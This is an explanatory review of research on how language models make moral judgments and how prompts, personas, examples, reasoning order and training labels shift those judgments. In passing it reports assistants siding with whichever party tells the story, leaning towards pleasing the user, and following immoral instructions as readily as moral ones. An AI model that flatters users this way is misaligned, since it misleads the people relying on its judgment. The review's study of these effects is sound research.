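Both people and models rated a doctor more favorably for reporting fraud. But people also suspected the doctor of some hostility and saw no more wish to help than in a doctor who kept quiet, while every model rated the doctor who reported fraud as kinder. Suspected hostility also lowered ratings of the doctor's character less in four of the five models than in people.

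The story doesn't give the doctor's motives, so neither the models nor the people are mistaken about the facts. Someone who has watched a workplace feud might find the models naive, while a former whistleblower might find the people unfair. The result counts against treating matching verdicts as a sign that models have copied ordinary moral thinking. Wu and Dreher also describe an earlier study by Grizzard and colleagues in which models' average ratings correlated almost perfectly with people's, even though the models' ratings differed from the human average on most scenarios.

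Kazuhiro Takemoto (2024) put the Moral Machine's dilemmas about self-driving cars to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. The models broadly shared people's preference for saving humans over pets and more lives over fewer, but their choices were more uncompromising.

Models may look more extreme than the public partly because each model is compared with the combined answers of millions of people. If 70% of the public would always save the larger group and 30% never would, their combined answers would look moderate, even though each person is as rigid as the model. A low temperature or post-training could explain the rest.

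### Text that shouldn't matter

*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, by Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, measures consistency, which doesn't require deciding which verdicts are right. Besides the everyday judgments in which Qwen3-4B became more disapproving, the researchers tested choices between two actions. In 687 of these choices, one action was plainly better, such as helping a hit-and-run victim instead of walking past. They put a short, unrelated story before each choice, such as one about a pleasant picnic or a foul smell.

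The paper's headline result, that such stories can shift moral judgments by over 30%, comes from one small model, Llama-3.2-3B. Unpleasant stories lowered its average probability of choosing the better action by more than 30 percentage points in the easy cases, but pleasant and neutral stories lowered it too. Compared with a neutral story, an unpleasant one lowered the probability by at most a little over ten points in any of the four models tested. Much of the large shift therefore came from adding any text before the question.

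GPT-4.1, the largest model tested, was much steadier. Its verdicts on everyday behaviour and on quarrels from a Reddit forum didn't shift significantly. People can be influenced in this way too. The researchers cite experiments in which shoppers were more helpful near pleasant smells and passers-by were less helpful near a noisy lawnmower. But the researchers didn't test people on the same stories, so we can't say whether the models were more distractible than people.

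Models also follow arguments that do matter, perhaps too readily. Chiu and colleagues replaced three models' reasoning with an expert's argument for the opposite conclusion, and the models changed their choice in 81% to 92% of trials. When the expert's argument supported the choice the model had already made, they changed it in 10% or less. A good argument should sometimes change a model's choice, but the experts had argued both sides of these dilemmas about equally well, so switching this often suggests the models don't have much of a view of their own.

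### Prediction or post-training?

All these results describe assistants, and it is hard to infer from an assistant's answers what prediction taught the model. Suppose an assistant condemns keeping hens in small cages in 95 answers out of 100. By the formula for reward training, post-training multiplies the odds of a verdict by some factor. If the base model already condemned the cages 90% of the time, a factor of about 2 is enough to explain the assistant's answers. If the base model reflected the 100 passages and condemned the cages 30% of the time, the factor is about 44. The assistant's answers are the same in both cases, though its view came almost entirely from prediction in the first and from the raters in the second.

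Kirgis says his study can't show where in training the differences from the public arise. Models from the same company tended to resemble one another, which fits the idea that post-training is responsible, since companies train on much of the same web text but choose their own raters and rules. But companies also select their data for next-token prediction, so the resemblance isn't conclusive. Kirgis also suggests that in questions about loyalty, loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which companies train for directly.

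Other studies also leave the cause of their results uncertain. *MoReBench* found that models reasoned better in Kantian and utilitarian terms than in terms of virtue ethics, possibly because those two theories are more common in academic writing, or as a side effect of training on people's preferences. Wu and Dreher list training text, post-training and the models' use of the rating scale as possible causes of their results.

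A few researchers have tried to separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training by comparing a base model with its own post-trained version. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found that assistants preferred inaction to action in moral dilemmas more strongly than people did. Most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. The researchers compared models with and without the training that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that this training was the likely source of both biases.

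Shaw and colleagues ran a similar comparison with their unrelated stories. Instruction training seemed to make two models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, more sensitive to the stories, but the pattern didn't hold across all the model families. The researchers suspect that prediction also contributes to this sensitivity, because stories often use a bad experience to excuse bad behaviour. When they let Qwen3-4B reason before answering, it wrote that an untidy roommate might have put the user "in a bad mood". The model was working out what somebody would probably do, though it had been asked what they should do.

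The strongest evidence that prediction supplies much of the moral knowledge comes from Alizadeh and colleagues, who found that base models could match chat models on everyday moral judgments without any human labels. Zhu and Lazar suggest that models acquire relevant concepts in the prediction stage and learn in post-training which ones to bring up and how to organise an answer. This is plausible. It fits their small models, which could list the experts' considerations but wrote weak analyses, and the GLM-4.5 model in the ladder experiment, whose preferences followed steady trends before post-training but became much more consistent after it.

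Comparing a base model directly with its post-trained version is difficult because a base model continues a question instead of answering it. Researchers have to change the prompt or read off the probabilities of set answers, so part of any measured difference comes from the method. They could reduce this effect by giving both versions the same text to complete, such as "An employee who jokes with competitors about his company's bad year is", and comparing the probabilities of the same few endings. Kirgis's 116 descriptions would suit this well because the public has already rated them. If a large base model was already milder than the public about disloyalty and harsher about cruelty, post-training couldn't fully explain the gap.

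## How prompts and conditioning change a model's moral judgment

A prompt can improve a model's moral answer in three ways. It can select a better kind of author from those the model has already learned, making the model more likely to write like that author. It can cancel random slips that the same author wouldn't make twice. Or it can make the model extrapolate, predicting an author better than any in the training text, which is the only one of the three that could produce a moral argument nobody has written.

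Most tests of these methods used post-trained assistants and scored their verdicts against those of crowd workers or Reddit users. A higher score therefore means closer agreement with ordinary people. This is an improvement if the model had been making obvious mistakes, but it would make the model's judgment worse on questions where ordinary people have a moral blind spot.

### Describing the author or source

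Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, express the effect of context in a short formula. Suppose a model's training text comes from only two sources, Wikipedia and Reddit. The probability of the next word is then

p(word | context) = p(word | context, Wikipedia) × p(Wikipedia | context) + p(word | context, Reddit) × p(Reddit | context)

If Reddit users completed "Keeping hens in small cages is" with "fine" 40% of the time and Wikipedia's editors did so 2% of the time, a model would give "fine" a probability of 21% when the context made both sources equally likely. Adding a few Reddit-like sentences might raise the probability that the source is Reddit to 95%, and therefore the probability of "fine" to about 38%.

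The extra sentences change how likely each source is, but not what either source tends to write. Describing a source therefore only selects between the two, so on any one question the model can at best match the better source.

A user can show a base model what kind of author to imitate by starting a document that such an author would write, with a title, a publisher and an opening paragraph in that author's style. Some developers have built source labels into training. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) traces the idea to CTRL, a 2019 model whose training documents began with codes that identified, for example, the website they came from. Users could type a code to get that kind of text.

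The evidence that describing a source improves moral answers is indirect. In "Moral Mimicry", naming a political identity changed the reasons models gave, and in Kocur's spelling test a few sample passages worked much better than a heading.

The wording of a question also suggests a source, even if the user doesn't intend it. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, 2026) took 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel. They had a model rewrite the posts without changing the conflict, then asked four assistants, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, who was at fault.

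Trivial edits to a story, such as changing the weather, changed 7.5% of the models' verdicts, no more than changed when the models were asked the same question again. Retelling the story in the third person changed 27.3% of the verdicts, and the models more often blamed everybody or nobody.

One explanation is that a chatty confession and a formal report resemble different parts of the training text, so the model continues them differently. Another is that the user is not a party to the dispute in the third-person version, so the assistant can't please the user by taking their side. The study can't separate these explanations, and it has no standard for deciding which version got the better verdict.

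### Asking for a wise or expert persona

Prompting a model to answer as a wise adviser can select the views of people whom others called wise, if the training text contains such people. If the prompt describes somebody wiser than anyone in the text, as Sutskever proposed, the model has to extrapolate. Because people are often called wise only after events have proved them right, prompting with the word "wise" should work best on questions that history has already settled.

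Most of the evidence on expert personas comes from outside ethics, and it is discouraging. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) tested 12 personas on six assistants. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, accuracy was 71.6% with no persona, 68.0% with a very short expert persona and 66.3% with a long one. One small model correctly worked out the chance of rolling at least three with two dice, but got it wrong after being told it was a mathematics expert.

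The personas improved performance on some writing tasks, and a "Safety Monitor" persona raised the refusal rate on one set of harmful requests from 53.2% to 70.9%. Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona brings out the habits of tone and format that models learn in post-training but makes it harder for them to recall facts.

*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026), which tested 38 expert roles on 1,140 open-ended questions, similarly concluded that personas mainly change the character of an answer and don't broadly improve ability. Roles helped most with requests for advice and in medicine and psychology, while plain prompts did better on explanatory questions in law, finance and science. Moral advice resembles the tasks on which personas helped, but on those tasks a judge can easily mistake a reassuring manner for good judgment.

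Tests on moral questions show small or inconsistent effects from role prompts. In *ProMoral-Bench*, Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues (2026) compared ten ways of prompting four assistants. On ETHICS, a set of short and mostly uncontroversial moral cases, Claude Sonnet 4 was 93% accurate with a role prompt and 94% accurate with the question alone. On Scruples, a set of longer Reddit disputes, a role prompt gave GPT-4.1 its best score of the ten methods, but only 60%.

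*Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) found that GPT-4o blamed the narrator of a dilemma more with an assigned persona than without one, while Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 blamed the narrator less. If personas reliably elicited better judgment, we would expect the models to move in the same direction, unless they had started on opposite sides of the right answer.

Models aren't morally neutral without a persona either. In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025), models that answered a standard moral foundations questionnaire without a persona averaged 4.41 for fairness and 1.95 for purity on a scale from 0 to 5. Other studies of assistants have found the same liberal pattern.

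### Showing the model examples

A user can also put worked examples before the question. Each example is evidence about who is writing, as in the calculation with careful authors, so this method mainly selects among the kinds of author the model can already imitate. This method worked best in the comparison by Thomas and colleagues.

The scores below combine results on ETHICS, Scruples and a set of ETHICS cases with one detail changed. Thomas and colleagues rescaled the results so that the worst in the study is 0 and the best is 1, so a score of 0.14 does not mean that a model was right 14% of the time.

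| Prompt | Moral score |
|---|---|
| Five examples with reasons | 0.967 |
| Five examples with verdicts only | 0.948 |
| Role | 0.934 |
| Make a plan, then answer | 0.894 |
| Bare question | 0.847 |
| Reason from first principles | 0.845 |
| Reason before answering | 0.827 |
| Apply stated values | 0.686 |
| Answer, then correct yourself | 0.143 |
| Thought experiment in several stages | 0.136 |

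The examples came from the same datasets as the questions, and Thomas and colleagues warn that this may have inflated the scores. The gain was largest where a model most needed to learn the dataset's conventions. On Scruples, which offers five possible verdicts, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 60% with five examples that included reasoning and no more than 49% with any other prompt. The examples probably taught it when Reddit users choose the verdict "everybody" and when they choose "nobody".

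So the examples seem to have led the model to answer as the people who labelled the data would. Putting well-argued pages on other subjects before the question, as in the test proposed for vintage models, would better test careful moral reasoning. That evidence is missing. The nearest substitute is Kocur's test, but a spelling is much easier to pick up than careful moral reasoning.

### Reasons before the verdict

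Because a language model writes one word at a time, reasons can affect its verdict only if they come before it.

Asking a model for reasons before its judgment can help in all three ways. It selects for authors who argue for their views instead of only asserting them. It removes noise by giving the model more steps in which to use a fact it would otherwise miss. A chain of reasons can also extrapolate by combining premises that no single author combined, as in the argument about fish, pain and angling.

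*Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models* (Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens, 2025) tested 12 models with published weights on four moral datasets. Asking for reasons before a verdict raised accuracy by an average of 3.6 percentage points compared with asking for a verdict alone. Adding a list of human values and care ethics, a theory that stresses empathy and duties within relationships, raised it by 3.7 points. Telling the model to derive its answer from basic premises raised it by 7.3 points.

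The last figure is probably too high. Chakraborty and colleagues chose first-principles reasoning as the best of six strategies after testing them on two of the 12 models and the same four datasets, so some of its lead may be luck. In the comparison by Thomas and colleagues, reasoning from first principles did no better than asking the question alone. The assistants they tested may already reason without being told to, which would leave less to gain. But Chakraborty and colleagues say in one place that small models gain most and in another that large ones do.

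Asking a model to explain its reasons before giving a verdict can also change the verdict without clearly improving it. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave four assistants the same unaltered posts and varied only whether the explanation or the verdict came first. The verdict differed in 22.8% of cases. The models blamed everybody or nobody 20.5% of the time when they explained first and 15.2% when they gave the verdict first. A model that has just written down what both people did wrong is presumably more likely to blame both.

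The researchers chose equal numbers of posts for each of four kinds of verdict, so the sample had more contested quarrels than the forum does, and the order of the answer would probably matter less for a typical post. Changing the format also affected models built to reason at length, and four of them changed 19.4% of their verdicts. Their verdicts agreed across formats in 37.9% of the cases where they rechecked their reasoning every time, and in 76.2% of the cases where they never did. This doesn't show that rechecking makes verdicts less consistent, because models recheck more on hard cases.

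### Opposing views and consistency checks

Asking for the best objection makes the model continue like an author who takes opponents seriously. Taking opponents seriously was one of the features that identified a careful author in the earlier calculation, but an objection is much weaker evidence of care when the user has asked for it, because a careless author can also produce one on demand. The request is useful mainly because it puts a consideration into the text that the model might otherwise have left out.

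A consistency check prompts the model to say whether it would give the same verdict on a similar case and, if not, what makes the difference. This can remove noise when the model's answers vary. It can also lead the model from widely shared premises to an unpopular conclusion, which is a form of extrapolation. *Incoherent Values?* found that models miss many of their own inconsistencies, so a prompt that names the similar case has an advantage over a general request to be consistent.

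Few studies test such checks directly. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) describes a suitable test, which pairs each moral scenario with three differently worded questions that all encourage the same moral theory without naming it. A model that applies the theory consistently should give the same answer to all three. The test measures only consistency, since a model could consistently apply a bad theory.

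General requests for self-correction did badly in the study by Thomas and colleagues, perhaps because a model asked to find a mistake may find one that isn't there. In one case, they changed a story about somebody who lit a cigarette on getting into a taxi so that the person lit it on getting out. The new version is harmless, and the model judged it correctly with the role prompt but wrongly with both the self-correction prompt and the multi-stage thought experiment.

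Thomas and colleagues tested only one version of each prompt and, to limit costs, ran the two longest on as few as 50 ETHICS cases per model. The results are stronger evidence against those particular prompts than against checking one's reasoning in general.

### Telling a model to avoid bias

The best-known evidence that moral instructions work comes from Anthropic's *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Ganguli, Askell and colleagues, 2023), which tested models with between 810 million and 175 billion parameters. One question described a grandson and his grandfather trying to book an Uber and asked which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. The description didn't include the answer, so answering "the grandfather" relies on a stereotype.

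In one experiment, researchers added a sentence asking for an unbiased answer and had the model first write out how it might avoid stereotypes. This cut the largest model's bias score by 84%. Larger models were more biased without the instruction and less biased with it. The effect appeared at about 22 billion parameters, though *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) argues that smaller models can also correct themselves.

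The researchers never told the models what bias was or how they would measure it. They note that human text contains stereotypes and also, perhaps less often, examples of people noticing and correcting them, and that a model can learn both. On this account, the prompt selects between patterns the model has already learned. Post-training probably helped too, because every model in the study had some training on human feedback, and more of it reduced bias.

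Other results in the same paper show that the instruction's effect depends little on anyone's moral insight. The researchers could change their request to make a model's choice of pronouns for people in various jobs either match the real share of women in each job almost perfectly or have no relation to it. In a question about admitting students to a law course, the largest model favoured white students over Black students by 3%, but with the instruction and written reasoning it favoured Black students by 7%. Some people would call that an over-correction and others fair redress, and Ganguli and colleagues leave the question open.

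In a later paper, *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) use the same kind of formula as *Steerable by Design*, but with a moral and an immoral "concept" in place of Wikipedia and Reddit. They repeatedly asked a 7-billion-parameter assistant to make its text less offensive, and used a linear probe to measure how toxic its internal representation was.

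The improvement from repeated moral instructions levelled off within about six rounds on average. An immoral instruction in the second, fifth or eighth round immediately moved the model's representation towards toxicity, even after several moral ones. We would expect the levelling off if an instruction selects between things the model already knows, because repeating the instruction adds nothing once the better option has been selected.

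Lee, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Intrinsic Moral Self-Correction with Mechanistic Interpretability*, similarly found that prompts shifted the activations of six models in much the same direction as vectors built by contrasting two kinds of text. Adding the shift directly to the activations, as Karvonen did with chess skill, could change behaviour more than the prompt did.

Others doubt that the models understand what they are correcting. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) reports that models aren't morally sensitive and make poor use of outside feedback. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Discourse Heuristics For Paradoxically Moral Self-Correction*, argue that the improvement relies on shortcuts based on how corrections are usually phrased. Measured bias could still drop a lot if both criticisms are right. But a model that has learned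 how people correct stereotypes may not help much with wrongs that people don't yet correct.

### Sampling several moral perspectives

Another method is to ask a model to answer from several points of view and then to make a judgment that addresses all the answers. For a question about assisted dying, the points of view might be those of a hospice nurse, a disabled campaigner, a Catholic priest and a utilitarian. Each prompt leads the model to imitate a different kind of author, and repeating each prompt several times removes slips. The final judgment may extrapolate, since it may respond to a combination of arguments that no author has faced.

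The main advantage of this method is that a rare view no longer has to turn up by luck. In the example of the 100 passages about hens, 20 answers to a bare question have a 64% chance of including the careful argument. A prompt that asks for the strongest case against the cages should produce some version of it nearly every time. A majority vote over the answers would then discard that argument, so the judge has to weigh the arguments instead of counting them, which requires the judgment the method is supposed to supply.

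The evidence most lacks tests that apply the whole procedure to moral questions and score the answers by something better than agreement with the public. The closest studies aren't encouraging. Chakraborty and colleagues tried 32 pairings of a value system with an ethical theory, and the best two, which used quite different theories, scored 62.7% and 62.3%. Changing the theory in the prompt may therefore matter less than expected, at least for matching a dataset's labels. When Todorov and colleagues let five models debate, the models moved towards simpler rules.

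### Labelling text by quality

Prompts select a kind of writing through clues that happen to be in the training text. Developers can add clearer clues by marking passages as good or bad during training, then ask the model for the good kind.

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, trained small models of 124 million parameters on text marked for offensiveness. A separate program scored each sentence, and the researchers put a "good" marker before the acceptable sentences and a "bad" marker before the rest. The models were trained to predict the text together with its markers. When the researchers had the models generate text starting from the "good" marker, the average offensiveness score of the output fell from 0.0141 to 0.0011, a drop of more than 90%.

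The model still learned from the bad sentences, so it lost little general ability, but it wasn't asked to imitate them. The method also worked better than ordinary prediction training followed by a correction stage, and it had similar success with personal information and badly formatted computer code.

Politeness is a poor measure of moral judgment. The scorer penalised rude or disrespectful comments that might make somebody leave a discussion. It could have given a courteous defence of slavery the "good" marker, and would probably have given the abolitionist Benjamin Lay's denunciations the "bad" one. A better test would have moral philosophers grade passages for the quality of their reasoning, but evidence from such a test is also missing.

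Castillo and colleagues replaced the two markers with 844 features, each described in words. A separate part of the model reads these features, so a few Reddit-like sentences in the text can no longer change them. Their 3-billion-parameter model responded more strongly to the features than comparable models did to prompts, and it resisted prompts designed to override the features.

Their tests measure control rather than moral quality. They discarded any feature that appeared in fewer than one in 100,000 stretches of text. This cutoff is sensible for a general-purpose control, but an unusual kind of moral reasoning might be rarer.

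Labels can also hurt a model's performance. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) trained models on artificial languages with and without labels. The models trained with labels were worse at inferring what kind of text they were continuing from a short prompt, but they caught up when the prompt was longer. If this carries over to English, a model trained on quality labels might do worse on a one-line moral question when the user leaves the label out.

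### Asking for more quality than the data contains

Korbak and colleagues compare their method to Decision Transformer, a 2021 system from reinforcement learning, which trains programs by reward. Decision Transformer learns from records of past games or robot movements, each labelled with the total reward that followed, called the return. In this approach, known as return-conditioned learning, the user asks for a high return to get good performance, and the model predicts the moves that usually came before a return that high.

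In 2022, David Brandfonbrener and colleagues showed that conditioning a model on a requested return needs stronger assumptions than older kinds of reinforcement learning. The requested return has to be common enough in the data, and outcomes must depend very little on luck. If a casino's records include one gambler who staked his house on a single number and won, a model trained on them and asked for an enormous return will imitate him, even though that bet usually loses.

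A moral quality label has the same weakness, but it comes from markers' mistakes rather than luck. Suppose markers give the top label to 90% of truly excellent passages and, by mistake, to one in 200 of the others. If 5% of passages are excellent, about 90% of those with the top label deserve it. If only one in 1,000 is excellent, about 15% do. Asking a model for text with the top label would then mostly produce the kind of text that markers mistake for excellent.

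Conditioning cannot select passages better than the best ones in the data. If the training passages are labeled from 1 to 10 and someone asks for a 12, the model can only extend the trends it has learned. Higher-scoring passages may consider more objections, in which case a 12 might be an improvement. They may also be longer and quote more philosophers, in which case a 12 might be very long and full of quotations. Asking an ordinary model for the wisest person imaginable involves the same uncertainty, but there the labels are scattered through the text and nobody has checked them.

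### Four prompts for one dilemma

In a hypothetical example, a café owner can save £40 a week by buying eggs from hens kept in small cages. She asks a model whether she should.

Suppose that, in the same 100 passages as before, an editor introduces the writer as wise in seven of the 70 approving passages, one of the 25 that condemn the cages without argument, and one of the five careful ones. Suppose also that 14 of the approving passages give reasons, and that two of those 14 and four of the five careful passages compare hens with other animals. An ideal predictor at temperature 1 that only selected matching passages would answer as follows.

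| Prompt | Matching passages | Approves | Condemns without argument | Condemns with a careful argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question | 100 | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| "Answer as a wise adviser" | 9 | 78% | 11% | 11% |
| "Give your reasons, then your verdict" | 19 | 74% | 0% | 26% |
| "Would you keep a dog this way to save the same money? If not, what is the difference?" | 6 | 33% | 0% | 67% |

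If the prompt contains only the question, the most likely reply is the most common answer, probably a remark that the cages are legal and margins are tight. Asking the model to answer as a wise person doubles the probability of the careful argument. It also makes approval of the cages more likely, because in this example editors mostly call people wise for holding respectable opinions. The reply might then be a measured paragraph about balancing compassion with running a business.

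Asking for reasons first makes the careful argument five times as likely, because it excludes writers who don't give reasons. But it lowers the total probability of condemning the cages from 30% to 26%. At a temperature near 0, the first three prompts would always produce approval.

The consistency check reverses the verdict, but much of that effect comes from the user's choice of a dog as the comparison. She could have asked whether she also refuses to buy bread, since ploughing and harvesting kill mice, and that would have favoured the authors who approve. A real model might do more than select among authors and notice by itself that it would not treat a dog this way. An experiment would need to look for that kind of reasoning.

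### How these methods fail

Asking a model for a wise answer can produce a stereotype of wisdom. The model has learned that people who are called wise usually write calmly, admit that both sides have a point and advise talking things over. These habits are much more common than good moral judgment, so they are easier to reproduce. The persona experiments are consistent with this, because personas reliably changed style but did not reliably make answers more accurate. A reader who scores answers on how thoughtful they sound won't be able to tell the stereotype from good judgment.

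Prompts can also get a model to argue fluently for either side of a moral question. Asking a model to match pronouns to employment statistics worked about as well as asking it to remove the link, and Liu, Mao and colleagues found immoral instructions as effective as moral ones. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva cite earlier work by Cheng and colleagues, in which models given each party's own side of a quarrel agreed with both in nearly half of the cases. A good argument from a model is therefore weak evidence for its conclusion unless the same model does noticeably worse when asked to argue the opposite.

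The context also includes what the user wants. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave assistants the Reddit posts with no instructions to judge, the share of answers blaming the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. Many replies offered sympathy and practical advice instead. Another model sorted these free-form replies into verdicts. Two human annotators agreed on the exact verdict only 66% of the time, but they agreed on whether the narrator was to blame 89% of the time. Sorting errors are unlikely to explain such a large drop.

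Across the study, the models blamed people slightly more when they insisted they had done nothing wrong. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink tea although caffeine made her anxious, and three of the four models said that nobody was at fault. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four changed their verdict to blame him. The models seem to have learned that people who insist on their innocence are often guilty, which is a reasonable guess about people in general but is irrelevant to this dispute.

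Emotional wording in a prompt has a similar effect. Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, added phrases such as "Feeling joy" to short descriptions of people's actions. Qwen-3-8B was the most easily swayed of the seven models tested. On a seven-point scale of acceptability, positive emotions raised its ratings by 1.21 on average, and negative emotions lowered them by 1.15. On a set of paired claims, the emotions reversed which claim the model rated as more reasonable in up to 20% of cases. Human participants did not shift in this systematic way, and GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash shifted much less than the small models.

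A user can test for some of these failures by retelling the story from the other person's side, or in the third person with the feelings removed. If the model's verdict changes, it depended on how the story was told.
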